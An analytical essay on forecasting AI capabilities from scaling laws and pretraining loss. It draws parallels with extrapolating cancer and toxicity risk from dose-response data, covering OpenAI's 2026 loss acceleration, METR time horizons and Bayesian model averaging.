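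A model's score on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 1.0% and the most tempting wrong answer 0.8%, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model raises these to 2.0% and 2.5%. Its loss on the correct answer falls from 4.6 to 3.9 nats, but it now chooses the wrong answer. To forecast the score, a researcher would need to predict how the probabilities of specific wrong answers change with scale.

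These correlations are for individual questions, so the average over a whole test may still be predictable, though averaging does not always help. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 review concludes that well-chosen scores remove some irregular behaviour but not all of it. Scoring rules therefore explain many sudden gains, but a developer can't assume they will explain the next one.

### Similar losses and very different capabilities

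Training after pretraining can change a model's abilities a great deal. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore end up with very different abilities.

Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

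| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o3's ECI score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's, although their losses differ by at most 0.002. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3.

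Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Similarly, in Stenbäck and colleagues' mice, the initial dose alone did not determine how many tumours would grow.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted a linear equation to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. This is a version of Prentice's test, because the release date should not improve the prediction if loss captures everything that matters. Scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved overall.

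The result barely changed when Ivanov calculated the loss on web pages, computer code or other text. But it comes from only 19 models, and the analysis uses release date as a proxy for everything that improved outside pretraining, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, which may depend more or less on those improvements.

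The difference matters for proposals to limit AI development by setting a minimum loss. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, such a limit could slow progress by about half at most. Companies would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers a potential danger of the proposal. They might also raise a model's loss on purpose. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could otherwise be highly capable.

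### A break in loss without a break in capability

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss began to fall faster but the capability indices did not rise faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. Neither Epoch's index nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar measure from the evaluation group METR, shows a change in trend at that time.

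Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered in a note on 5 December 2026. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses them well can work through a problem, check its answer and try again. Getting better at this can raise scores even when the base model hardly improves, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mainly from better use of tokens and its recent ones mainly from better base models, the indices could rise steadily throughout.

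The first half of this account has good support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come after pretraining. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth measure was based on a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. We would expect this pattern if much of the gain came from more attempts and more tokens, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this test and could have missed a change.

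The second half is harder to accept without further evidence, because it requires other gains to have slowed just as pretraining sped up. The size of that slowdown depends on how much a given improvement in loss raises the ECI score. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, and neither was a reasoning model. If lower loss explained the whole difference, an improvement of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. Even a quarter of that effect would equal the entire 14-point yearly rise in ECI, leaving no gain to attribute to better use of tokens. The METR researchers' explanation therefore works only if lower loss now adds far fewer points than this comparison implies. The comparison probably does overstate the effect of lower loss, because GPT-4.5 was also the newer model and may have had better training after pretraining.

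The indices and the loss series also cover different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in a *Shortform* thread begun in 2024 that the overall ECI trend mostly reflects whichever company is ahead. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. An industry-wide index can therefore obscure a change in OpenAI's progress when another company is ahead.

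METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. Researchers could test this note's explanation by giving OpenAI's models from before and after February 2026 the same tasks with a strict limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, scores under the limit should have risen faster since February 2026 than before, even though scores without the limit stayed on their old trend.

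## When the curve itself changes

A forecaster can extend a curve correctly and still be wrong about a case that follows a different curve. Radiation scientists treat this as a separate problem from extrapolation. To apply the risks measured in atomic-bomb survivors to American and European workers, regulators need one correction for the difference in population and another for the difference in dose rate.

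AI forecasters have a similar problem because a scaling law describes one training recipe, and developers keep changing theirs.

### From bomb survivors to other people

Stomach cancer shows why the population matters. It has long been much more common in Japan than in the United States. If radiation multiplies a person's existing risk, a given dose should cause few extra stomach cancers in Americans. If it adds a fixed amount of risk, Americans should get as many as the survivors did. In 2006 the BEIR VII committee calculated both for 100,000 American men of various ages, each receiving 100 mGy. Multiplying gave 25 extra cases and adding gave 280. The committee could not establish which was right, so it took a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, with 70% of the weight on multiplying:

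25^0.7 × 280^0.3 ≈ 52

It then divided by 1.5 to allow for low doses and slow exposure, which left 34 cases. Radiation scientists call this divisor the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF).

The usual derivation starts from the equation a·d + b·d², in which pairs of radiation tracks cause the squared term. A straight line from zero to the risk at a high dose D has a slope of a + b·D, but the true slope near zero is only a. The ratio between them is

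DDREF = 1 + (b/a)·D

Slow exposure has the same effect. If a person receives a dose D in k equal parts, far enough apart for cells to repair the damage, the total risk is a·D + b·D²/k. With many parts, the second term almost disappears. One factor can therefore apply to both low doses and low dose rates, provided the equation is right.

The survivors' cancer data give different factors for women and men. The straight line for women makes b zero and the factor 1, while the upward bend for men implies a factor a little above 2 at 1 Gy. BEIR VII, which used earlier survivor data together with animal experiments, chose 1.5, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.3. The ICRP has used 2 since 1990. The ICRP's estimate of roughly 5% added risk per sievert has already been divided by 2, so a factor of 1 would bring it close to 10%.

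Germany's radiation protection commission recommended dropping the factor in 2014. Leuraud and colleagues' study of nuclear workers is a good argument for doing so, since it found almost the same risk per sievert in the workers as in survivors of working age. Other evidence is less clear. In 2017 Roy Shore and colleagues pooled studies of slow exposure and found that the risk per unit of dose was about a third of the survivors' risk, but without the workers at the Soviet plutonium plant Mayak, the risks were about equal.

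In 2015, Benjamin Haley and colleagues challenged the assumption that risk follows a·d + b·d², using 15 animal studies that BEIR VII had not included. From animals that received their dose all at once, they estimated a factor for dose and dose rate between 0.9 and 3.0. When they added animals with slow exposure, the estimate was at least 4.8. The two estimates should agree if the equation is right. Because they don't, the single factor may combine two effects of different sizes.

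For people, the plausible values range from about 1 to 3. This uncertainty is small compared with the 5,000-fold spread in the virtually safe doses for dieldrin, but it applies even at doses where nobody disputes the survivors' own risk.

### OpenAI's loss record

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the core purpose of a scaling law as deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. The law can guide that decision because the rest of the training recipe stays fixed. In a trend over calendar time, each point is a different model, and the developer may have changed the architecture, the data and the amount of compute since the previous one. Anyone who extends such a trend assumes that future changes will together produce progress at the same rate as past ones.

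In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of loss over calendar time for 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain calculated two rates from it, 0.022 and 0.156 nats a year, which are the slopes of two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The second slope is 7.1 times the first, but Techkoll reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is sensitive to the fit because the earlier slope is so small. If that slope were 0.035 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4.5.

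A model's loss depends only loosely on its release date. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, ten months before GPT-5.2, yet GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. If OpenAI had kept releasing models of that size, the line for 2022 to 2025 would have been steeper and the later break smaller.

A forecaster who fitted a line only to the models from 2022 to 2025 would have predicted a fall of about 0.018 nats between February and December 2026. METR's second line falls by 0.130 nats over those ten months. At the old rate, that fall would have taken until early 2032.

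The standard formula for a forecast's uncertainty would have given too narrow a range. Suppose the forecaster had eight models, spaced evenly over the three years to the end of 2025, with a scatter of 0.02 nats around the line. The 95% band for December 2026 would extend only 0.07 nats on each side of the forecast, which was 0.11 nats too high. The formula accounts for scatter and for error in the slope, but not for a change in what OpenAI was doing.

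Extending the new line is no safer, because a fall of 0.156 a year from about 0.77 in December 2026 would bring the loss to zero in about five years. That is impossible unless every token of the code is perfectly predictable, so the decline has to slow at some point, though the record doesn't show when.

### Why scaling laws pointed to a slowdown

Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws would have suggested slower progress in 2026. Each time compute grows by the same factor, the loss falls by less than it did the time before. For example, if the excess loss starts at 0.40 nats, the exponent is 0.18 and compute grows fourfold a year, the loss falls by 0.088 nats in the first year, 0.069 in the second and 0.054 in the third.

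A better training recipe acts like extra compute. If it reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, researchers say that effective compute has tripled. Steady improvement in recipes therefore makes each year's fall in loss larger than it would otherwise be, but the falls still shrink from year to year. For the fall in loss to speed up sevenfold, effective compute has to start growing much faster.

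The size of the speedup depends on the floor, which nobody outside OpenAI can estimate from published information. The table uses a starting loss of 0.90, close to GPT-4o's, and keeps the exponent at 0.18.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute for a yearly fall of 0.022 | Growth for a yearly fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.9-fold | 4,500-fold |

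A larger budget and some ordinary improvements could explain the break if the floor is low, but if the floor is 0.7, the break would require a fundamentally better way of training. OpenAI published no compute figures with the losses, so outsiders can't tell whether its models moved further along one curve or onto another. The plot against FLOP that Raschka asked for would largely settle this.

### Whether the measurement could create the break

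One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. If it produced 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, an equally good model's loss per token would be about 0.03 nats higher.

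An uncorrected tokenizer change of this kind would have hidden more than a year of progress at the old rate. It would make the earlier line too flat, so the true ratio could be perhaps five instead of seven. But GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost two years before the break, so the tokenizer change can't explain why loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses together and has less effect on the differences between them. Suppose the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats from token to token. With only 10,000 independent tokens, chance would typically change the average difference by 0.005 nats. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real error would be larger, but it would have to be more than twenty times as large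 to account for a fall of 0.13 nats.

A more serious worry is that the test set contains only code. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it predicts everything else slightly worse. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that recent models may do better on the test set because developers now train them on more code. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided comparing models by their loss on a fixed text because their models had learned from different data.

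The open models that Ivanov studied provide some evidence against this explanation. Their losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, even though their developers used different training data. OpenAI's models could still be an exception, particularly on code in the company's own style. OpenAI could check by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose, including text written after the models finished training.

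### Delayed work, larger runs and help from AI

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple account of a real break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model with the internal name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the problems with large runs were solved, OpenAI could also use computing capacity that it had built up in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for another very large run, which usually takes three or four months.

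*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released later in 2026, likewise credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas. This is consistent with gw's account, though a product announcement is weak evidence.

The arithmetic is also plausible. With a floor of 0.5, the old slope implies that effective compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, far below the fourfold growth in the example above. If effective compute then grew 16-fold in a single year, equivalent to two years of fourfold growth, loss would fall by about 0.157 nats, almost exactly METR's figure. The match depends on the assumed floor, since with a floor of 0.7 the same growth would reduce loss by only half as much.

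AI systems may also have contributed. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data came from work that automated researchers could do, such as training small models on different versions of a data set and comparing the results. OpenAI's researchers could have used AI this way in 2026.

The timing makes it unlikely that AI started the break. A model finished in early 2026 came largely from research done in 2025, and in March 2025 the best public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour only about half the time. Pachocki wrote that AI might bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would put its largest effect after the break began. AI could have played a bigger part in the models that followed Spud.

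Anthropic's loss record, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, helps separate these explanations. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the preceding years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Because the companies used different test data, only the change in slope within each record can be compared, not the losses in nats.

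If help from AI were the main cause, both companies should have sped up by similar amounts, since both had capable coding models. A backlog at OpenAI fits the difference better, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up at all. Something common to both companies, such as larger data centres or help from AI, probably contributed, but two companies are too few to estimate how much.

The next few models should provide better evidence. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the delayed research and spare computing capacity. If AI is speeding up the research itself, the fast decline could continue for longer. Cotra and Denain left one unreleased internal model in OpenAI's record out of their fit, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss is well below GPT-6.2's. The decline had therefore not stopped by then, but one more model is compatible with either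 explanation.

### Gains from data and from model design

Researchers have tried to measure how much improvement comes from better recipes rather than larger budgets. Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* used the losses, dates and training compute of 231 models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. The interval is wide because newer models have usually also been larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

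Patel and Han avoided this problem with an experiment. They took open model recipes and public data sets typical of the years 2019 to 2025, then trained models on many combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The data ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to much larger collections filtered by software that predicts which pages will improve a model.

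They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, since adding the separate effects of data and design explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Halving the compute needed every eight months is faster, at 2.8-fold a year or about 500-fold over six years.

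The difference in scale may explain part of this gap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites evidence that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gains a larger advantage over the older LSTM architecture as compute grows. A change that improves the exponent of a scaling law has this effect. Suppose an experiment at 10^19 FLOP finds that two recipes perform equally well, but the new one has an exponent of 0.20 and the old one 0.18. The new recipe needs 2.5 times less compute to match the old one at 10^23 FLOP, and five times less at 10^26 FLOP.

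Patel and Han think the main value of better model design was to make very large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments with small models can't measure that benefit. They also expect filtering data carefully to help large models less, because a large model can learn from mediocre text without losing much, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Both effects would make data look more important at 10^19 FLOP than it is in the largest runs. Their study leaves out AI-written data, which the leading companies use widely.

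The gain in compute from a new recipe is the closest counterpart in AI to the dose-rate factor, because both convert a result from one set of conditions to another. The gain can be much larger than a factor of two, but it is also easier to measure. Radiation scientists can compare dose rates experimentally in mice but not in people, whereas developers can train a series of small models with each recipe and see whether the gap grows with compute.

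### A doubling time that halved

METR's time horizon is another calendar trend that changed. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the best public model had reached about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows 10-fold a year, up from 3.3-fold.

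The two reports are twenty months apart. Starting from one hour, a seven-month doubling time gives a forecast of about seven hours for November 2026, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives 47 hours. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, nearly four times the slower forecast. METR had introduced new and harder tasks by then, so the comparison is only approximate. The 2025 report also included a faster estimate based on progress since 2024, a doubling time of about four months. Only a few models supported that estimate, but it proved more accurate than the seven-month one.

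The acceleration does not depend much on how METR estimated human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the trend up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

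A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easy range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so progress may have looked too fast in those years. The easy range can't explain the rapid doublings since then, when horizons were longer than 30 minutes.

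Epoch AI tested whether a forecaster could have found the right curve in time. It fitted eight equations to the early part of each of four capability records and scored their predictions for later models. On the three records where progress sped up, including METR's horizons, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data did not determine the growth rate. Until OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, forecasters had no data to fit the line for reasoning models.

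## Averaging over models

When several equations fit the same data about equally well, a researcher can combine their predictions instead of choosing one equation. This method, called model averaging, gives more weight to the equations that fit better. European food regulators now prefer it for analysing animal experiments, and machine-learning researchers have applied the same idea to scaling laws.

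### From fits to weights

The usual calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of equations and give each a prior, the probability that it is right before anyone looks at the data. Researchers often give them all the same prior.
2. Fit every equation to the data.
3. Calculate each equation's Bayesian information criterion, BIC = −2·ln(likelihood) + k·ln(n). The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the fitted equation, k is the number of estimated constants and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better.
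4. Multiply each prior by exp(−BIC/2), then divide by the total so that the weights add up to one:

w_i = prior_i·exp(−BIC_i/2) / Σ_j prior_j·exp(−BIC_j/2)

The averaged prediction is the sum of the equations' predictions, each multiplied by its weight.

Take three of the equations fitted earlier to the dieldrin experiment, which used 334 mice. With equal priors, the results are:

| Equation | Constants, including background | BIC above the lowest | Weight | Dose for 10% extra risk | Dose for one in a million |
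|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0.54 ppm | 0.000005 ppm |
| Weibull | 3 | 0.9 | 26% | 1.1 ppm | 0.001 ppm |
| Probit | 3 | 0.3 | 34% | 1.3 ppm | 0.1 ppm |

The one-hit equation gets the largest weight even though it fits worst. Its poorer fit raises its BIC by 5.5 points relative to the probit equation, but having one fewer constant lowers it by ln(334), or 5.8 points. Some toxicologists use AIC instead of BIC in the same formula, as in *Anemia risk in relation to lead exposure in lead-related manufacturing*. AIC adds only 2 points per constant, which would cut the one-hit equation's weight to 9%.

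For a 10% extra risk, the weighted average of the three doses is 0.95 ppm. A toxicologist could instead average the three curves and find the dose at which the averaged curve reaches 10%, which is 0.93 ppm. The two methods nearly agree at this risk, but for a risk of one in a million their answers differ by a factor of more than 2,000, even though they use the same fits and weights. Averaging the doses gives 0.03 ppm, because the probit equation's estimate is so much larger than the others. Averaging the curves gives 0.000013 ppm, because nearly all the averaged risk at low doses comes from the one-hit equation.

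### Benchmark doses

Toxicologists mostly use averaging to estimate a benchmark dose, the dose that produces a chosen small effect such as 10% extra risk. In *Risk of internal cancers from arsenic in drinking water*, Morales, Ryan and colleagues found that risk estimates from 42 villages in Taiwan, where wells in some areas contain a lot of arsenic, were sensitive to the choice of equation. *Bayesian Model Averaging with Applications to Benchmark Dose Estimation for Arsenic* (2006) later proposed averaging to estimate the benchmark dose for lung cancer there. For animal experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, Wheeler and Bailer studied averaging in *Properties of Model-Averaged BMDLs* (2007). Earlier work had shown that simply averaging the equations' lower limits on the benchmark dose could give unreliable intervals.

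The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended model averaging in 2017. Its 2018 *Update of the risk assessment on 3‐monochloropropane diol and its fatty acid esters*, which concerns contaminants that form during vegetable oil refining, shows the method working well. In one data set, no equation had more than 24% of the weight, so choosing only one would have discarded most of the weight. Six equations shared 98% of the weight, and their benchmark doses differed by less than a factor of two.

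*Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) describes the Bayesian version that EFSA adopted that year. Each equation's constants now have priors too, so each fit produces a probability distribution for the benchmark dose. EFSA mixes these distributions according to the equations' weights and takes the 5th percentile of the mixture as the lower limit. The weights use the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior for the equation's constants. BIC is a rough approximation to the marginal likelihood.

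EFSA's default set has eight models for yes-or-no outcomes and 16 for measurements such as organ weight, where it combines eight curves with two assumptions about how animals in the same group vary. All models have equal prior probability unless an assessor justifies and documents a different choice. More and colleagues recommend the Bayesian version partly because the result of one experiment can become the prior for the next.

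### Arsenic at low doses

Arsenic was a harder case because regulators wanted to know the cancer risk at doses lower than most in the Taiwanese data. Concentrations in southwest Taiwan ranged from 10 to 934 micrograms per litre, while the US limit for drinking water is 10.

In 2020, researchers re-analysed two studies that had tracked lung and bladder cancers in Taiwanese residents exposed to arsenic. They adjusted the case counts for other differences between people and for exposures shorter than a lifetime, and estimated the uncertainty in each dose, including arsenic from food. They then fitted many equations, weighted them by BIC, and calculated the average risk at each dose with a 95% range.

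Toxicologists often forbid curves that rise very steeply just above zero dose. These researchers relaxed that restriction to represent more of the uncertainty, and averaging kept the steepest curves from dominating. Equations that fitted the data adequately still gave very different risk estimates at the lower doses typical of the United States. The differences remained after averaging over the equations, and the researchers concluded that the model uncertainty was substantial.

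Other evidence on arsenic does not settle the matter. *Case-Control Study of Arsenic in Drinking Water and Lung Cancer* cites a US expert committee's estimate that lifetime exposure at 10 micrograms per litre may cause up to one cancer per 300 people. *Arsenic in Drinking Water and Lung Cancer Mortality in the United States* found no measurable increase in counties with 3 to 59 micrograms per litre, but it compared county averages, as Cohen's radon study did. According to *Arsenic in Rice and Rice Products Risk Assessment Report* (2016), from the US food and drug regulator FDA, chromosome damage may justify a straight line at low doses, but other likely mechanisms, such as oxidative stress, may not. FDA specifically asked outside reviewers to comment on how it had weighted its arsenic models.

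### What the weights leave out

The main objection to averaging is that the weights depend on how well each equation fits at the tested doses. Suppose the dieldrin researchers had used ten times as many mice at the same doses and found the same tumour rates. The probit equation's weight would rise from 34% to 94%, and the one-hit equation's would fall to almost zero. On the averaged curve, the dose for a one-in-a-million risk would rise more than 400-fold, from 0.000013 to 0.006 ppm, with no new measurements below 1.25 ppm. The probit equation would gain this weight because it matches the tumour rates between 1.25 and 5 ppm slightly better, which is poor evidence about its shape at a dose 200 times lower.

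Similar equations also count more than once. If the set contained two copies of the Weibull equation, their combined weight would be 41% instead of 26%. Real sets don't contain exact copies, but Wheeler, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative risk assessment*, note that the Weibull and multistage equations can both become the one-hit equation when their constants reach a limit. In that case, a set with all three contains the same curve three times. EFSA reduces this problem by leaving out equations that are special cases of others. Splitting one prior among similar equations would also help, though someone would have to decide which ones are similar.

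Model averaging gives no weight to equations left out of the set. EFSA's eight equations for yes-or-no outcomes all rise steadily with dose, so none has a threshold or a hormetic dip. Averaging works only if at least one equation is close to the truth, as More and colleagues acknowledge, so they compare the best one with the observed rates. That comparison can detect a poor fit at the tested doses but not a wrong shape below them.

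### Putting biology into the priors

Defenders of averaging can reply that the data need not determine everything. Wheeler and colleagues use priors to make implausible shapes unlikely without ruling them out. For example, a Weibull exponent below 1 makes the curve infinitely steep at zero dose, so their prior gives such exponents a probability of less than 1%. These exponents then matter only when the data strongly favour them.

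One example is an experiment in which hamsters drank water containing N-nitrosomorpholine, a carcinogen. The share of hamsters with abnormal cell growth in the airways was 0% in the control group, then 50%, 53% and 73% as the dose rose. Curves that were not allowed to be very steep near zero did not fit the data, while unrestricted curves gave a lower limit of zero for the benchmark dose, which a regulator cannot use. The Bayesian average gave a benchmark dose of 0.16 mg/kg/day with a lower limit of 0.01.

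In another example, all ten rats exposed to 3.1 ppm of the gas methyl isocyanate developed lesions, but none did at 0.6 ppm or below. These data show only that the curve rises somewhere between the two doses. Ordinary fitting makes the rise as abrupt as the software allows. The priors favour a gentler rise and therefore a lower benchmark dose. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that different priors would give different results. *The Long Goodbye*, a paper on the family of soot chemicals that includes benzo[a]pyrene, reports that experts now agree on using soft limits like these priors instead of hard limits.

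Analysts can also use priors to express a view about very low doses. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) describes a meeting of 17 experts who discussed model averaging as a way to handle uncertainty about the equation. Almost all of them still preferred a straight line below the observed range, mainly because people differ in sensitivity and chemicals can add to existing disease. Wheeler and colleagues tested a set of priors that gives half the probability to the one-hit equation and divides the rest equally among eight others.

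In the dieldrin example, raising the one-hit equation's prior from a third to a half increases its weight from 40% to 57% and lowers the dose for a one-in-a-million risk by about 30%. At very low doses, the averaged risk is roughly the one-hit equation's risk multiplied by that equation's weight. The average is therefore only as accurate as the estimated probability that the response is linear at those doses, and evidence for that probability has to come from biology or other chemicals.

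A toxicologist can avoid relying on this one probability by reporting the full range of estimates. For dieldrin, the toxicologist would tell the regulator that the dose could be anywhere from 0.000005 to 0.1 ppm, and which equation gives which value. This is more informative than an average of 0.000013 ppm. The regulator still has to choose a limit, but it is then clear that this choice is a judgement about how cautious to be.

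### A network trained on artificial scaling curves

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, average over many curves by training a neural network on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves drawn from a prior. Some fall smoothly, some fall with one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again, as in double descent. They randomize the positions of the breaks and each segment's constants and highest and lowest values, and add noise to each curve.

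During training, the network receives the early part of a curve and learns to assign probabilities to the values that follow. Given the start of a real curve, it produces a forecast and an uncertainty band in one step. The result approximates an average over all the curves in the prior, weighted by how well each matches the observed part. The researchers only need to be able to draw curves from the prior, not write it as a formula.

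The network's typical error on 72 image-recognition curves was 2.8%, compared with 4.1% for Caballero and colleagues' broken power law. The network also did better on double descent. However, an ordinary power law with a floor was slightly more accurate on a few simple language-modelling curves, with an error of 0.10% against the network's 0.13%.

Lee and colleagues also trained versions of the network on narrower priors, and the typical errors show how much the choice matters:

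| Artificial curves in the prior | Image recognition | Language tasks | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 3.8% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Breaks, but no rises | 3.2% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| Breaks and rises | 2.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |

Including rises in the prior's curves helped with double descent but made the language forecasts worse, because the language curves are simple. The researchers had adjusted the prior by hand until its curves resembled real ones. If those real curves included some of the test curves, the adjustment may have helped the network.

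During training, if a curve was falling where the part shown to the network ended, the hidden part never contained another break. The uncertainty bands for falling curves therefore don't account for new breaks. Lee and colleagues excluded these breaks because they considered them too hard to predict and feared that including them would make the bands too wide. The network did learn that a rising curve will eventually fall, but pretraining loss usually falls as compute grows, so its bands usually have this limitation. In one double-descent example, the network was shown only the first fall and failed to predict the rise.

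The NeuNeu network described earlier instead learns from the training histories of real models. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), it predicts five percentiles of future accuracy, from the 10th to the 90th. Its prior is in effect the range of behaviour in those histories.

### How the prior sets the width of the band

A simple calculation shows what ruling out breaks can do to a long forecast. Take the high-floor curve from the earlier example, with a floor of 1.7 nats and runs at up to 10,000 times the compute of the smallest. If the curve never breaks, the loss at 100 million times is 1.78. Now suppose that every tenfold increase in compute has a fixed chance of a break, which is equally likely to double or halve the exponent. Allowing for at most one break, and ignoring all other uncertainty, gives these results:

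| Chance of a break per tenfold increase | Chance of no break in the existing runs | 95% band at 100 million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 1.78 only |
| 10% | 66% | 1.72 to 1.85 |

If the prior chance of a break is 1% per tenfold increase, the chance of a break in either direction before the target is about 2%, so a 95% band leaves out breaks in both directions. If the prior chance is 10%, the band has to include them. The existing runs barely help to choose between the two priors, since an unbroken record is likely under both.

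Priors over the floor have a similar effect. The curves with floors of 1.6 and 1.7 nats nearly coincide over the existing runs but eventually differ by 0.1 nats. If the losses from five runs, each with noise of 0.02 nats, fell exactly on the high-floor curve, equal priors would give that curve 78% of the weight. A forecaster who began with nine-to-one odds on the low floor would still give it 72%. A prior on the exponent works the same way, because the fit ties the exponent to the floor.

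An average can also be the wrong summary. Only the low-floor curve ever reaches a loss of 1.70, so the average compute required is infinite. A more useful summary is that, with equal priors, there is a 22% chance of reaching that loss with 770 million times the compute of the smallest run.

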